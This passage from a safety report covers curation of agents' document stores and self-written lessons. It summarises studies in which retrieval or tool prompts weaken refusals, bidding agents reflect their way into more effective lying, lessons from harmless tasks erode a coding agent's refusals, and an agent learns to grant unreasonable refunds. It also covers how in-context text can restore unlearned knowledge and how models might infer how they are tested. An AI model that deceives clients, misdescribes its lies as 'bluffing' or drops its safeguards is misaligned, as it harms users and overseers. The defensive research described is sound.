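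The notes an agent saves also need labels. If an agent saves a summary of a restricted protocol while working for a trusted user, the summary needs the same label as the protocol. Otherwise, the agent may later retrieve it in another user's session.

### Why web access undoes a curated store

Open web access can raise the floor that the closed-book score sets. If R(M, web) is the agent's recoverability with store M and open web access, and R(∅, web) is its recoverability with web access alone, then

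R(M, web) ≥ R(∅, web)

for every M. If a fact is easy to find online, the right-hand side is already high, and removing documents from the store hardly matters. Curation can still protect private facts, such as the name of the person who reads the logs. Bloomfield and colleagues limit their scheme to newly created data, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) makes the related point that nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web.

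O'Brien and colleagues doubt that an agent with web search adds much danger, since the user could run the same searches. This argument is fair for a fact on the first page of results. It is less convincing if the agent reads hundreds of pages and assembles an answer the user wouldn't have found, and it doesn't apply when the concern is what the agent itself might do with the information.

A curator can switch web search off, limit it to approved sites, or give the agent a frozen and screened copy of selected pages, like the 800 pages in Lin and colleagues' benchmark. Screening live pages as they arrive keeps more of the web available but is much less secure. If a hundred pages contain a dangerous fact and the filter has an independent 95% chance of catching each page, the chance that at least one gets through is more than 99%. The restriction has to cover every tool that can fetch a page,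 because an agent without a search tool may still be able to run a script that downloads the same text.

### Does retrieval make a model less safe?

Companies train models to refuse harmful requests. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether giving models text from a well-curated store changes that, using 11 models and 5,592 harmful questions. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved text.) For each question, a keyword search picked five paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and the model had to answer using only those. Another model judged whether each answer was unsafe.

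The share of unsafe answers rose markedly for eight of the 11 models when they were given documents. For Llama-3-8B, it rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Only 5.3% of the sets of five documents contained one that An and colleagues classified as unsafe, and when all five were safe, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. Removing every unsafe document would therefore have lowered its rate by only about a seventh. Adding safe documents raised GPT-4o's rate from 3.6% to 11.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

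An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Some models put harmless information to harmful use, such as by turning a paragraph about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. Others ignored the instruction to use only the documents and added dangerous knowledge from their weights. However, An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe only if two models agreed that it was, so some of the "safe" documents may have contained harmful material.

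Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, compared five models on their own with agents that used the same models to search Wikipedia or the web. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 96% on its own, 85% with Wikipedia, and 85% and 89% with two different web agents. Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate fell from 96% to 68% with Wikipedia and to 55% with one of the web agents. In a further test with a Llama model, retrieving a single document caused most of the decline. Adding safety instructions to the prompt helped in most cases, but it lowered the refusal rate of GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia to 76%.

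Yu and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of retrieved text makes models less safe, but their agents also had tools and instructions for using them, which the plain models lacked. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, found that such tools and instructions can weaken refusals without any retrieved documents. Llama 3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% when the same requests came with an agent's instructions and tool descriptions.

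Pan and colleagues traced most of the effect to the structured format in which developers write tool descriptions, a problem that changing the document store would not fix. A longer prompt alone had little effect on the model's internal signal for refusal, and rewriting the descriptions as plain text restored much of that signal. They therefore built a safeguard that first judges each request alongside the plain-text descriptions and passes it to the normal agent only if it seems safe. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%.

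Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated the possible causes more cleanly. They chose the documents themselves instead of using search, and asked five models 346 of their harmful questions under four conditions. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct.

| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
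| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Removing the document with the answer, while leaving others on the same topic, brought every model back to roughly its score without documents or below it. This is good evidence that curation can work. Scores below that level probably don't reflect a loss of knowledge, because models given unhelpful documents more often said that they lacked the information, and a user could tell them to ignore the documents.

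The researchers also had three classifiers vote on whether each answer was harmful. When the models were given documents on the same topic, the rate of harmful answers stayed about the same or fell for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, but rose slightly for Phi and clearly for Qwen. Qwen refused one question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents, but when given documents on the topic, it noted that they did not contain the answer and then offered its own steps. Random documents made every model safer, so a longer context is not enough to cause the increase in harmful answers.

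Harmless documents alone can therefore make some models less safe, but the effect varies a lot between models. Qwen's share of correct answers rose by only 1.4 points, which suggests that the documents had more effect on how readily it answered than on its knowledge. All these models are small or have newer successors, so a curator should repeat the comparison on the model the agent uses.

If a model refuses to answer in the closed-book test, evaluators can add a few on-topic documents that don't contain the answer. This may lead the model to reveal what it knows.

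Leaving harmful documents in the store can also make an agent refuse harmless questions. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that this can happen when harmful text is among the retrieved passages. For example, a medical researcher might get no answer to an ordinary question because the search also returned a paragraph about poisons.

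## Managing the lessons an agent writes for itself

People write most of the documents in a store, and a curator can check them before the agent reads them. An agent that learns from experience also adds its own advice on how to act, sometimes after every task. This advice can make the agent better at deceiving people or more willing to carry out harmful requests, even if every entry looks harmless.

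### How a lesson changes what an agent does

The agent attempts a task and then reads the record of the attempt, including the result. It writes down what it should do differently, and the harness saves this as a lesson. When a similar task comes up, the harness puts the lesson into the context, and the agent reads it before acting. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, write one round of this loop as

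zₖ = f_reflect(τₖ, g)

πₖ₊₁ = f_update(πₖ, zₖ)

Here πₖ is the agent's written strategy after k rounds, τₖ is the record of the latest attempt, g is the goal that guides the reflection, and zₖ is the resulting insight. The same model computes both functions, and its weights do not change.

A model's behavior can still change, because its actions depend on both its weights and its context. For example, a customer-service model might offer a refund for a late parcel one time in twenty, but most of the time if its context also includes a note that refunds have earned top ratings. DeChant points out that examples in the context can override parts of a model's safety training, and that several hundred examples do this more effectively than a few. An agent that recalls many of its own past episodes could therefore weaken its safeguards by accident.

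Because the weights never changed, a curator can restore the behavior the agent had before it wrote the lessons by emptying the lesson library, as long as no copies remain elsewhere. This only helps if the earlier behavior was acceptable.

### Bidding agents that learned to lie better

Ying and colleagues tested this loop in 50 scenarios in which two agents compete for a contract. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. A junior developer would charge as little as $3,500 but needs 21 days, while a senior developer needs only ten days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet both conditions, so both could gain by lying. A client agent, played by GPT-4o, picks the winner from the bidders' statements alone. An audit agent, also played by GPT-4o, compares each statement with the bidder's true profile and counts the false claims.

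The bidders were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which newer models have since replaced. Some runs explicitly allowed the bidders to misrepresent themselves. In the others, the instructions told them to highlight their strengths and did not mention deception.

Without any lessons, the agents told at least one falsehood in 84% to 98% of single-turn sessions, in which each bidder makes one proposal. The rate was at least 84% even when the instructions did not mention deception. One agent in each pair then learned whether it had won and what the client thought, analyzed the reasons and wrote a new strategy. The table shows percentages before and after one round of this reflection, under the neutral prompt, which gave no advice about honesty.

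| Model | Sessions won, deception allowed | Sessions with a falsehood, deception allowed | Sessions won, deception not mentioned | Sessions with a falsehood, deception not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 12 → 56 | 94 → 98 | 8 → 44 | 88 → 94 |
| DeepSeek | 4 → 24 | 92 → 94 | 4 → 20 | 84 → 92 |
| Kimi | 0 → 30 | 94 → 96 | 2 → 32 | 88 → 92 |
| GPT-5 | 8 → 46 | 98 → 96 | 6 → 48 | 94 → 98 |
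| Grok | 10 → 42 | 90 → 90 | 10 → 40 | 86 → 90 |
| Gemini | 6 → 46 | 94 → 98 | 4 → 36 | 90 → 96 |

The agents lied about as often as before but won far more contracts. With deception allowed, Qwen's average number of false claims per session fell slightly, from 3.88 to 3.82, while its win rate rose from 12% to 56%. Ying and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned to lie more effectively. That is plausible, but reflection may also have improved the honest parts of a bid, such as how well it addressed the client's worries, and the study does not separate the two effects.

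They also tried steering the reflection in ten of the scenarios with three of the models, while allowing deception. The honesty-guided prompt told agents not to lie because being caught would ruin their reputation, and the deception-guided prompt told them to win at all costs.

Honesty-guided agents could still win, and Gemini won every session. Falsehoods appeared in about 40% of turns, compared with 82% for Gemini after neutral reflection. But Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, up from about 3.7. Ying and colleagues interpret this as extra rhetorical effort, although they define the measure as a count of false claims. By that definition, these agents told more lies overall, but in fewer turns. Kimi made almost as many false claims after honesty-guided reflection as after deception-guided reflection (5.5).

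Ying and colleagues tested whether strategies that agents had learned in one scenario would transfer to nine others. Agents with no lessons won 11% to 22% of these sessions. After deception-guided reflection, Gemini and Qwen won all of them, whereas Qwen won 67% after honesty-guided reflection. Ying and colleagues describe honest strategies as fragile outside their original setting, which seems too strong because 67% is still at least three times the rate without lessons.

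The agents in the study reflected only once, so it does not show whether deception keeps growing over many rounds. The scenarios also favored lying, because the client could not check any claim and a caught liar lost no future business. Relying on GPT-4o as judge is a smaller concern, because in a sample of 50 sessions, human experts agreed with its choice of winner 96% of the time and largely agreed with its counts of falsehoods.

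The win rates are harder to interpret. The client was told to name one of the two bidders, yet before reflection neither bidder won more than 12% of single-turn sessions with any model. Ying and colleagues don't explain what happened in the other sessions, so some of the increase after reflection may come from how they counted wins.

### What deleting the lessons would achieve

Pruning lessons may stop an agent from getting better at deception, but it does not remove the deception the agent started with. When the instructions did not mention deception, the average win rate across the six models rose from 6% to 37%, and the share of sessions with a falsehood rose from 88% to 94%. Deleting the new strategies would presumably reverse both changes, leaving agents that win few contracts but still lie in 88% of sessions.

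This fits the earlier distinction between tactics, which a store can hold, and willingness to mislead, which belongs to the model. Pruning the store might help a company that only wants to prevent successful fraud, but a company that wants honest bids needs a different model, different instructions, or someone to check each bid before it goes out.

A curator also has to keep deleting lessons, because a single round of reflection produced all of these gains, and an agent that can still write lessons might regain them after its next lost contract. Clearing the library once a month could leave the agent with its improved tactics for most of the month, so the curator has to control what enters the library too.

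### Harmless tasks that weakened refusals

Lessons can also make an agent more willing to do harm even when none of its past tasks were harmful. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B work on 50 ordinary software problems and distill strategies from its attempts over three rounds. They then gave it 160 requests to write malicious software, once without the lessons and once with them in its context.

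Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Successful attacks, where the agent wrote code that met the request, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of responses were neither, probably because the code was incomplete or irrelevant.

The lessons may not have caused the whole drop. The second prompt also encouraged the agent to use its earlier strategies on the current task, and Shao and colleagues did not test the same prompt with irrelevant text in place of the lessons. Pan and colleagues showed in their work on tool descriptions that instructions alone can sharply reduce an agent's refusals.

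There is some evidence that the content of saved experience matters too. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that saved experience of carrying out tasks contributes substantially to the loss of safety, whereas saved experience of refusing limits the success of attacks. However, agents that read saved refusals also complete fewer harmless tasks.

Shao and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, telling the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide independently. Refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and successful attacks fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. The instruction is worth including because it takes almost no effort to add, but it recovered only 12.5 of the 45 percentage points by which refusals had fallen.

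### Learning the wrong lesson from success

An agent can also draw a harmful conclusion from accurate records. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent records of three past successes and three past failures, and then a new request. In one medical case, the records showed that reassuring patients had worked well. The new patient had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

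Without the records, none of the seven models acted against the interests of the user or the company. With them, leading models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in more than 60% of cases. The average across models was 71.8%, and telling the agents to treat the records as references reduced it to 51.4%. Shao and colleagues wrote the records to point toward a bad choice, so these figures show how easily past success can mislead an agent but not how often it would in ordinary use.

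The researchers also let a customer-service agent build up its own records over 100 simulated conversations, and tested it on ten requests after every tenth conversation. Its behavior stayed stable until around conversation 60, when it abruptly became less safe. Between conversations 50 and 60, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, which taught it to associate refunds with good ratings. This was a single run with few test requests, but it shows that one bad experience can be enough to make an agent less safe. A curator who tests the agent only every few months could miss such a change for a long time.

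### Why screening each lesson would miss this

A curator might try to screen lessons with the same classifiers that screen documents. Suppose h(m) is 1 if the classifier flags lesson m as harmful and 0 if it does not. The library M passes when h(m) = 0 for every lesson in it. But the curator also needs to know q(M), the share of harmful requests that the agent refuses when it can read the library. For Shao and colleagues' coding agent,

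q(∅) = 99.4% and q(M) = 54.4%

Shao and colleagues did not run such a classifier, but it would probably not have flagged advice on fixing software. A typical lesson might be "reproduce the bug first, then make the smallest change that fixes it". Every entry can pass and the agent can still become much less safe, because the effect depends on how the model reacts to the lessons together.

The refund lesson would pass too. "Customers who received refunds gave high ratings" is true and contains nothing dangerous, but the agent infers something harmful from it.

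Lessons about deception can also be worded mildly. When Ying and colleagues asked agents to assess their own conduct, Kimi described giving misleading information as "bluffing", a normal part of bargaining. A classifier that looks for mentions of lying could miss a lesson worded this way. Screening is still useful for removing passwords, customers' names and dangerous procedures, but a curator needs other controls to prevent changes in behavior.

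### Who may write, and what counts as success

In *Learning by Doing* (November 2026), Chalef, Evans and colleagues describe one system with such controls, a commercial service that turns records of agents' work into skill files. They work for Zep, which sells the service.

In Zep's system, no agent writes directly to the library. The harness records each attempt as a list of events with an outcome. A model called the Reflector then proposes a change, such as adding a skill, correcting part of one or merging two. The Reflector must cite the events that support each claim, and ordinary software checks that those events exist. A second model, the Curator, judges whether they support the claim. This separation comes close to DeChant's rule that agents should not edit their own memories, but still lets the system learn from those memories.

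The system also treats an agent's own report of success as weak evidence. Strong evidence has to come from an authorized person, or from a tool or outside system that the company has registered for the purpose. Only successes with strong evidence can support a new skill. Failed attempts can supply warnings but not steps to follow. A failure followed by a successful retry counts as one piece of support, not two.

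Other research supports checking lessons before saving them. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, finds that libraries with some such check usually outperform those that accept whatever the agent proposes. In one system, removing the model that checked new skills lowered the share of tasks solved from 71.1% to 41.1%.

However, these checks establish only that a task succeeded, not whether the agent acted honestly. A client's signature on a contract counts as outside confirmation even if the bidding agent lied to get it, and so does a customer's high rating for an unreasonable refund. Zep's rules could therefore admit the same lessons that made the agents in the other two studies worse.

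A company could deal with this by registering a second verifier that compares each bid with the bidder's true prices and schedule, as Ying and colleagues' audit agent did, and marks a dishonest win as a failure. When two verification records for an attempt conflict, Zep's system does not automatically admit a skill from that attempt, so a person would have to review the case.

The second verifier should not be the agent itself. According to the audit agent, Gemini recognized only 67% of its own deceptive statements after deception-guided reflection, and Qwen recognized 70%. Both models recognized all of their deceptive statements after neutral or honesty-guided reflection.

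### Review by people

By default, Zep's system automatically admits skills that pass its checks. A company can instead require a person to approve every skill, or only those that use certain tools, such as one that moves money. The person must be logged in, because the credentials that software uses cannot grant approval. Chalef and colleagues chose automatic approval so that a new skill can help with the next task. That suits low-risk work, but a company worried about deception has reason to review any skill that involves reporting to people or persuading them.

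Reviewers should check lessons for missing conditions as well as harmful content. DeChant imagines a household robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbor's apartment. When asked to bake, the robot lets itself into the apartment, because it never understood that the owner had asked permission. Zep's format has separate fields for when to use a skill, when not to use it and when to stop, which makes such gaps easier to notice. A lesson about refunds should include the condition that company policy allows the refund.

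Combining lessons can also remove a condition. In one of Chalef and colleagues' tests, two similar tasks had opposite rules. One concerned songs a user had "liked and downloaded", and the other concerned songs that were "liked or downloaded". The system merged the two procedures and kept only one rule. In two of the nine combinations of model and reasoning effort tested, the agents then did worse on those tasks than they had without any skills.

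Skill files that contain programs need a further check when an agent reuses them for something new. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, a tool made for the harmless first task could be risky in the second. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In a separate example, an agent wrote a program that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The program left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient. Shao and colleagues recommend scanning each tool before saving it and having a model check it again in each new setting, though they did not test this.

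### Ranking and expiry

Libraries need pruning even when nothing in them is dangerous. Li describes an experiment in which a model picked the right skill 92% of the time from a library of 64 skills, but only 64% of the time from a library of 256 skills. In another system, stopping the regular pruning and merging made the library 4.5 times as large and lowered the share of tasks solved from 35.6% to 31.1%.

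Zep's search software favors skills that have worked before. It multiplies each skill's text-matching score by a weight,

w = (k · n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t)

where n is the number of separate tasks that support the skill, t is the number of later uses with a confirmed outcome, s is how many of those succeeded, and k is a constant that sets how much the original evidence counts. If k is 4, a new skill with one supporting task starts at 0.5. After nine successes in ten uses, its weight rises to 0.79. After only two successes, it falls to 0.29.

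Ranking lessons by their success is sensible if success means good work. If lying wins contracts, a lesson in lying rises in the ranking each time it works. Expiry has a similar problem when it depends on use. Zep can retire new skills that agents don't use, but a persuasive lesson in deception would probably get plenty of use. A fixed expiry date avoids this, because every lesson has to pass the checks again to stay in the library. Fixed dates also catch outdated advice, such as steps for a form the company has since changed.

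### Restoring an earlier version

Shao and colleagues advise companies to log every change an agent makes to itself, mark versions known to be safe and make sure they can return to one. In the refund example, a curator could restore the library from round 50, before the bad lesson appeared.

The curator would also have to delete the record of the unreasonable refund, or the agent could draw the same conclusion from it again. Zep's system links each skill to the records behind it. When somebody deletes a record, every skill that cites it immediately becomes unavailable, and the system then tries to repair those skills without that evidence.

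Some systems restore earlier versions automatically. Li describes one that reverses a change if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. This rule detects only falling performance. It would have kept the bidding agents' new strategies, because the agents won more contracts as they learned. A safety rule has to measure refusals and honesty instead.

### Testing the agent with and without its library

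Since lessons can change behavior without looking harmful, a curator has to test the agent itself. The curator can use the same with-and-without comparison that measures curation, running the agent with an empty library, the current library and the proposed one. The test should include harmful requests and situations in which lying would benefit the agent. It should also include ordinary tasks, because a library full of refusals may look safe while making the agent less useful. A fourth run with irrelevant lessons would show whether the content matters or only the length of the prompt. Shao and colleagues' coding experiment lacked this control.

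Zep does not test whether a proposed library of lessons makes the agent less safe, but a company can require this test before the system admits a skill. A failed test blocks all the related changes. The curator can then remove half of the new lessons and test again to narrow down the cause. This search may not trace the problem to one lesson if many harmless lessons produce the effect together.

Such comparisons are already common for performance. Li cites a study of 49 public skills for software work, of which 39 brought no improvement and three made results worse. Chalef and colleagues ran larger comparisons on customer service for a bank, programming with everyday apps, and business operations. A strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, first attempted the tasks, and their system turned its confirmed successes into skills for three cheaper models. The skills raised the share of tasks solved by 4.5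 to 18.8 points in all 26 combinations of model, reasoning effort and benchmark. Chalef and colleagues were testing their own company's product, and they did not measure refusals or honesty.

The results also indicate how much ability a curator can remove by deleting skills. On the banking tasks, skills added 17.0 points where the stronger model had always succeeded and 0.6 where it had never succeeded. A weaker model can therefore gain a procedure it lacks from a library. Deleting that procedure would remove most of the benefit, but deletion changes little where the weaker model already knows what to do.

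A smaller experiment used text-based household games and an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, which learned from its own attempts. With a library of 22 skills, the model won 75.4% of games in unfamiliar rooms, up from 42.8%. Its success rate on tasks that required heating an object rose from 4% to 65%. Every prompt in these runs included the same solved example, which only involved putting an object somewhere. When Chalef and colleagues replaced it with one that matched the type of game, the model won 74.6% without any skills. One relevant example helped about as much as the whole library, so deleting the library would barely limit a user who could supply that example.

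## What a model can rebuild from its context

A passage in the prompt can supply dangerous knowledge, just as one solved example there can stand in for a skill library. In-context relearning happens when a model regains a missing ability by reading about it in its context, with no change to its weights. Anyone who can add text to the context may therefore be able to restore knowledge that a developer has kept out of the weights. A model can also infer some withheld facts from text the curator has allowed.

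### Why perfect unlearning is not enough

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) makes the general argument. It applies when developers want a model to be unable to do something, such as help build a weapon. It leaves aside privacy, the original purpose of unlearning, where a person wants their data removed from a model. The argument has four premises.

1. At best, unlearning produces a model just like one that never trained on the forbidden material.
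2. Language models can learn a new task from a description or a few examples in the context.
3. A model that never trained on the forbidden material still has the general knowledge it needs to understand a description of it, because permitted tasks need the same knowledge.
4. Somebody can put such a description in the context.

If all four hold, even a perfectly unlearned model can do the forbidden thing once its context explains how. With f as the original model, f′ as the model after unlearning, and x as a forbidden request, there is some prompt for which

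f(x) ≈ f′(prompt + x)

Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". Their definition also covers knowledge that the model never learned, so training-data filtering has the same weakness.

A curator can do the most about the fourth premise. The text in an agent's context comes from the user, the store and the tools, and the curator controls the store and some of the tools. If users can paste in any text, leaving a document out of the store only limits users who don't already have it.

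The second premise is a matter of degree. Shumailov and colleagues grant that models cannot perfectly solve every task from a description alone. They ran no experiments, so they don't show how long the description or how capable the model must be, or how much of the lost performance comes back.

They conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. But they expect such filters to be limited, because whether a passage is harmful can depend on the rest of the conversation. Refusals can also give information away. If a model refuses to explain one chemical recipe and explains the others, a malicious user learns which one matters. A document store has a similar problem if its search tool replies "access denied", since this confirms that the document exists. It is safer for the tool to return the results it would return if the document were not there.

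### The tiger and the zebra

Shumailov and colleagues divide knowledge into axioms, which are the smallest units, and theorems, which a model can build from them. Their example has six axioms (ear, eye, tail, big, striped, gallops) and three theorems:

ear + eye + tail → cat

cat + big + striped → tiger

big + striped + gallops → zebra

Suppose a developer forbids the subject of tigers and removes the concept from a model perfectly. The model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped". A user can write "let's call a big, striped cat a T", and the model can then reason about Ts. Removing "cat" as well would not help much, because the user could define a cat by its ears, eyes and tail. Removing "striped" would make the model worse at answering questions about zebras, which are allowed.

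In a more realistic case, a developer may want a model to help with high-school chemistry but not with bombs. Removing every text that uses the word "bomb" leaves the chemistry in place, and a user can describe a substance with the right properties under another name.

The tiger example makes relearning look easier than it often is, because the missing definition fits in one sentence. The temperatures and timings in a laboratory protocol don't follow from general biology, so a user would have to supply most of the protocol. The example also assumes that the user already knows what a tiger is, and so gains only what the model can then do with the concept.

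### Giving a filtered model the passage

O'Brien and colleagues tested in-context relearning on the models they had trained without hazardous biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers from the hazardous collection. Each question had to have a single answer that experts would know without the abstract, and had to be hard for non-experts without the abstract but trivial with it. The models took the test closed-book and then open-book, with the abstract in the context.

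The filtered models, like the unfiltered model, did well on the open-book test. Filtering had kept the facts out of their weights without reducing their ability to use text they were given.

Circuit breaking disrupts a model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. Filtered models that also had this treatment resisted answering correctly even when given the abstract. But no defense withstood a combined attack, in which the researchers first retrained the model on hazardous text and then gave it the abstract.

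The open-book result shows that filtering alone cannot make an agent safe if the agent can search for the missing text. The filtered models had little of this knowledge in their weights, so their success depended on having the abstract. For an agent built on such a model, recoverability is low with an empty store, R(∅), and high with the full store, and curation can remove most of the difference.

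However, the test mainly measured reading. A model that can pick the right answer out of an abstract may still be unable to plan an experiment, especially one with only 6.9 billion parameters. Stronger models would probably make better use of the same text.

Circuit breaking also has a disadvantage for a company that opens restricted documents to trusted users, because a model that cannot use a protocol in its context can't help the vaccine laboratory with it either. The company could give trusted users a filtered model and give everybody else a version that also has circuit breaking. This is more promising for a hosted service than for a downloadable model, because users of a hosted service usually cannot do the retraining half of the combined attack. The company would have to be careful with its own retraining, though, since training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit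 breaking.

### How far a text can teach a skill

O'Brien and colleagues supplied facts that their models lacked. To find out whether text can also supply a missing skill, researchers need a model that certainly lacks that skill. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that asking a model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove the later knowledge. Some researchers therefore train "vintage" models only on old text instead.

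In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a vintage model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. They also tested a series of vintage models on a standard set of Python programming problems. Because the training text predates digital computers, the models had to learn from a few Python functions in the context. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and the problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct.

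The vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web. They still solved some problems, and their scores rose slowly with more training compute. According to Levine and colleagues, every correct answer was either a simple one-line program, such as adding two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the context included a function that encoded messages by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

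A few examples therefore gave these models only the beginnings of a skill, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models could use a missing fact as soon as they read it. Poor scans of old documents may have held the vintage models back, and larger models might do better, but the result suggests that how much a model gains from a text depends on the related knowledge in its weights. This helps a developer who can filter a whole field out of the training data more than it helps the curator of an ordinary agent, whose model has already learned from a great deal of code and science and may need only a short reminder.

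The project also shows how hard it is to keep facts out. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents containing anachronisms, but their 13-billion-parameter model could still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later facts can get in through a misdated document or a modern introduction to an old book.

### Inferring what no document states

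So far, somebody has had to supply the missing text. A capable agent may not need this if the permitted documents imply the withheld fact. Let W be the knowledge in the weights, M the store, and C(·) everything the agent can work out from a given body of knowledge. Deleting every document that states a fact F ensures that

F ∉ M

but the curator needs

F ∉ C(W ∪ M)

The second condition is stricter, and it depends on the model. If a company switches to a model that reasons better, C grows, and a store that was safe may become unsafe even though its documents haven't changed.

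Suppose a company wants to hide who reads the logs on Fridays, and the curator has deleted every document that names this person. A staff list still shows that the security team has five members, so a guess is right 20% of the time. The holiday calendar shows that two of them never work on Fridays, and a training record shows that a third has no access to the logs. An agent that reads all three documents can narrow the choice to two people and be right 50% of the time. Removing the calendar would lower this to 25%, but other people need it.

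A mosaic attack assembles harmless pieces into something forbidden. Shumailov and colleagues mention such attacks only briefly, as a reason to doubt that teaching a model to avoid a subject would be enough. In An and colleagues' study of retrieval, Llama-3-8B gave some unsafe answers even when every passage it received was safe. The dangerous content may have come from the model's weights, so the study does not show how often harmless passages are enough to produce an unsafe answer.

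In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested under more controlled conditions whether a model could learn a censored fact from indirect evidence scattered across its training data. They retrained GPT-3.5 on statements of distance, for example that "City 50337" is 16,900 kilometers from Sydney. They used five hidden cities, with about 5,000 statements for each. No statement named the hidden city, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers from it.

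The researchers then asked the retrained models to identify City 50337, which was Paris, without putting any distances in the context or letting them reason step by step. Across the five cities, the models named the right one 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred to answer a question about which food people commonly eat in the city. With foods from neighboring countries as the other options, they gave the right answer a probability of 57%.

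In another experiment, Treutlein and colleagues trained models on documents that each gave the result of one coin flip. The coin landed heads 70% of the time for some models and 80% for others. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no single document could reveal the answer. The probabilities that the models later gave for the two options correctly identified the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

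The method was unreliable on harder problems. Models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could often write down the rule connecting them, even one like x + 883, but they struggled with more complicated rules. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge in this way. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion about what models can infer from separate facts in their training, even though its researchers placed related facts next to each other and trained models on examples of the reasoning. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where Treutlein and colleagues compared them, and both models are now old.

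A model may be able to infer facts about oversight in the same way. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites work in which models inferred the behavior they were being trained to display. A model might also work out something about how its developer tests it, even if the developer had filtered out every description of the tests.

In the city experiment, the evidence reached the model through retraining, whereas an agent would find it in a store. Treutlein and colleagues also tried putting up to 200 of the statements in GPT-3.5's context, and it essentially failed to identify the cities. This should not reassure a curator, because they did not allow the model to reason step by step and gave it no tools. An agent that can run code could solve the problem directly. If pᵢ is the position of a known city and dᵢ is its stated distance from the hidden one, a short program can search for the point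 x that minimizes

Σᵢ (distance(x, pᵢ) − dᵢ)²

and then look up which city is there. One distance places the hidden city somewhere on a circle, a second usually leaves two points, and a third usually decides between them. The curator would have to notice that a few distances, all of them harmless, give the answer away.

### Discoveries that no document contains

Vintage models have mostly failed to go further and find something that nobody had written down. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it some of the evidence and ideas that led to quantum theory and relativity, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which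 is close to the modern idea, but most of its answers only imitated the language of old physics.

Zhang also reports an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues at MIT gave a model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

In January, Zahavy (2026) argued in *LLMs can't jump* that language models could plausibly prove what follows from given premises but were structurally unable to invent premises such as Einstein's. Later results make such a sharp limit harder to defend. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Zhang quotes Mullainathan calling this real conceptual progress because the AI introduced small new abstractions, although it also drew on ideas from the literature.

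Even if Zahavy were right, a curator would still have a problem, because a model can deduce some dangerous facts from known premises. For instance, a flaw in a published encryption method follows from the method's description. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced two improved attacks that its researchers had found using the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

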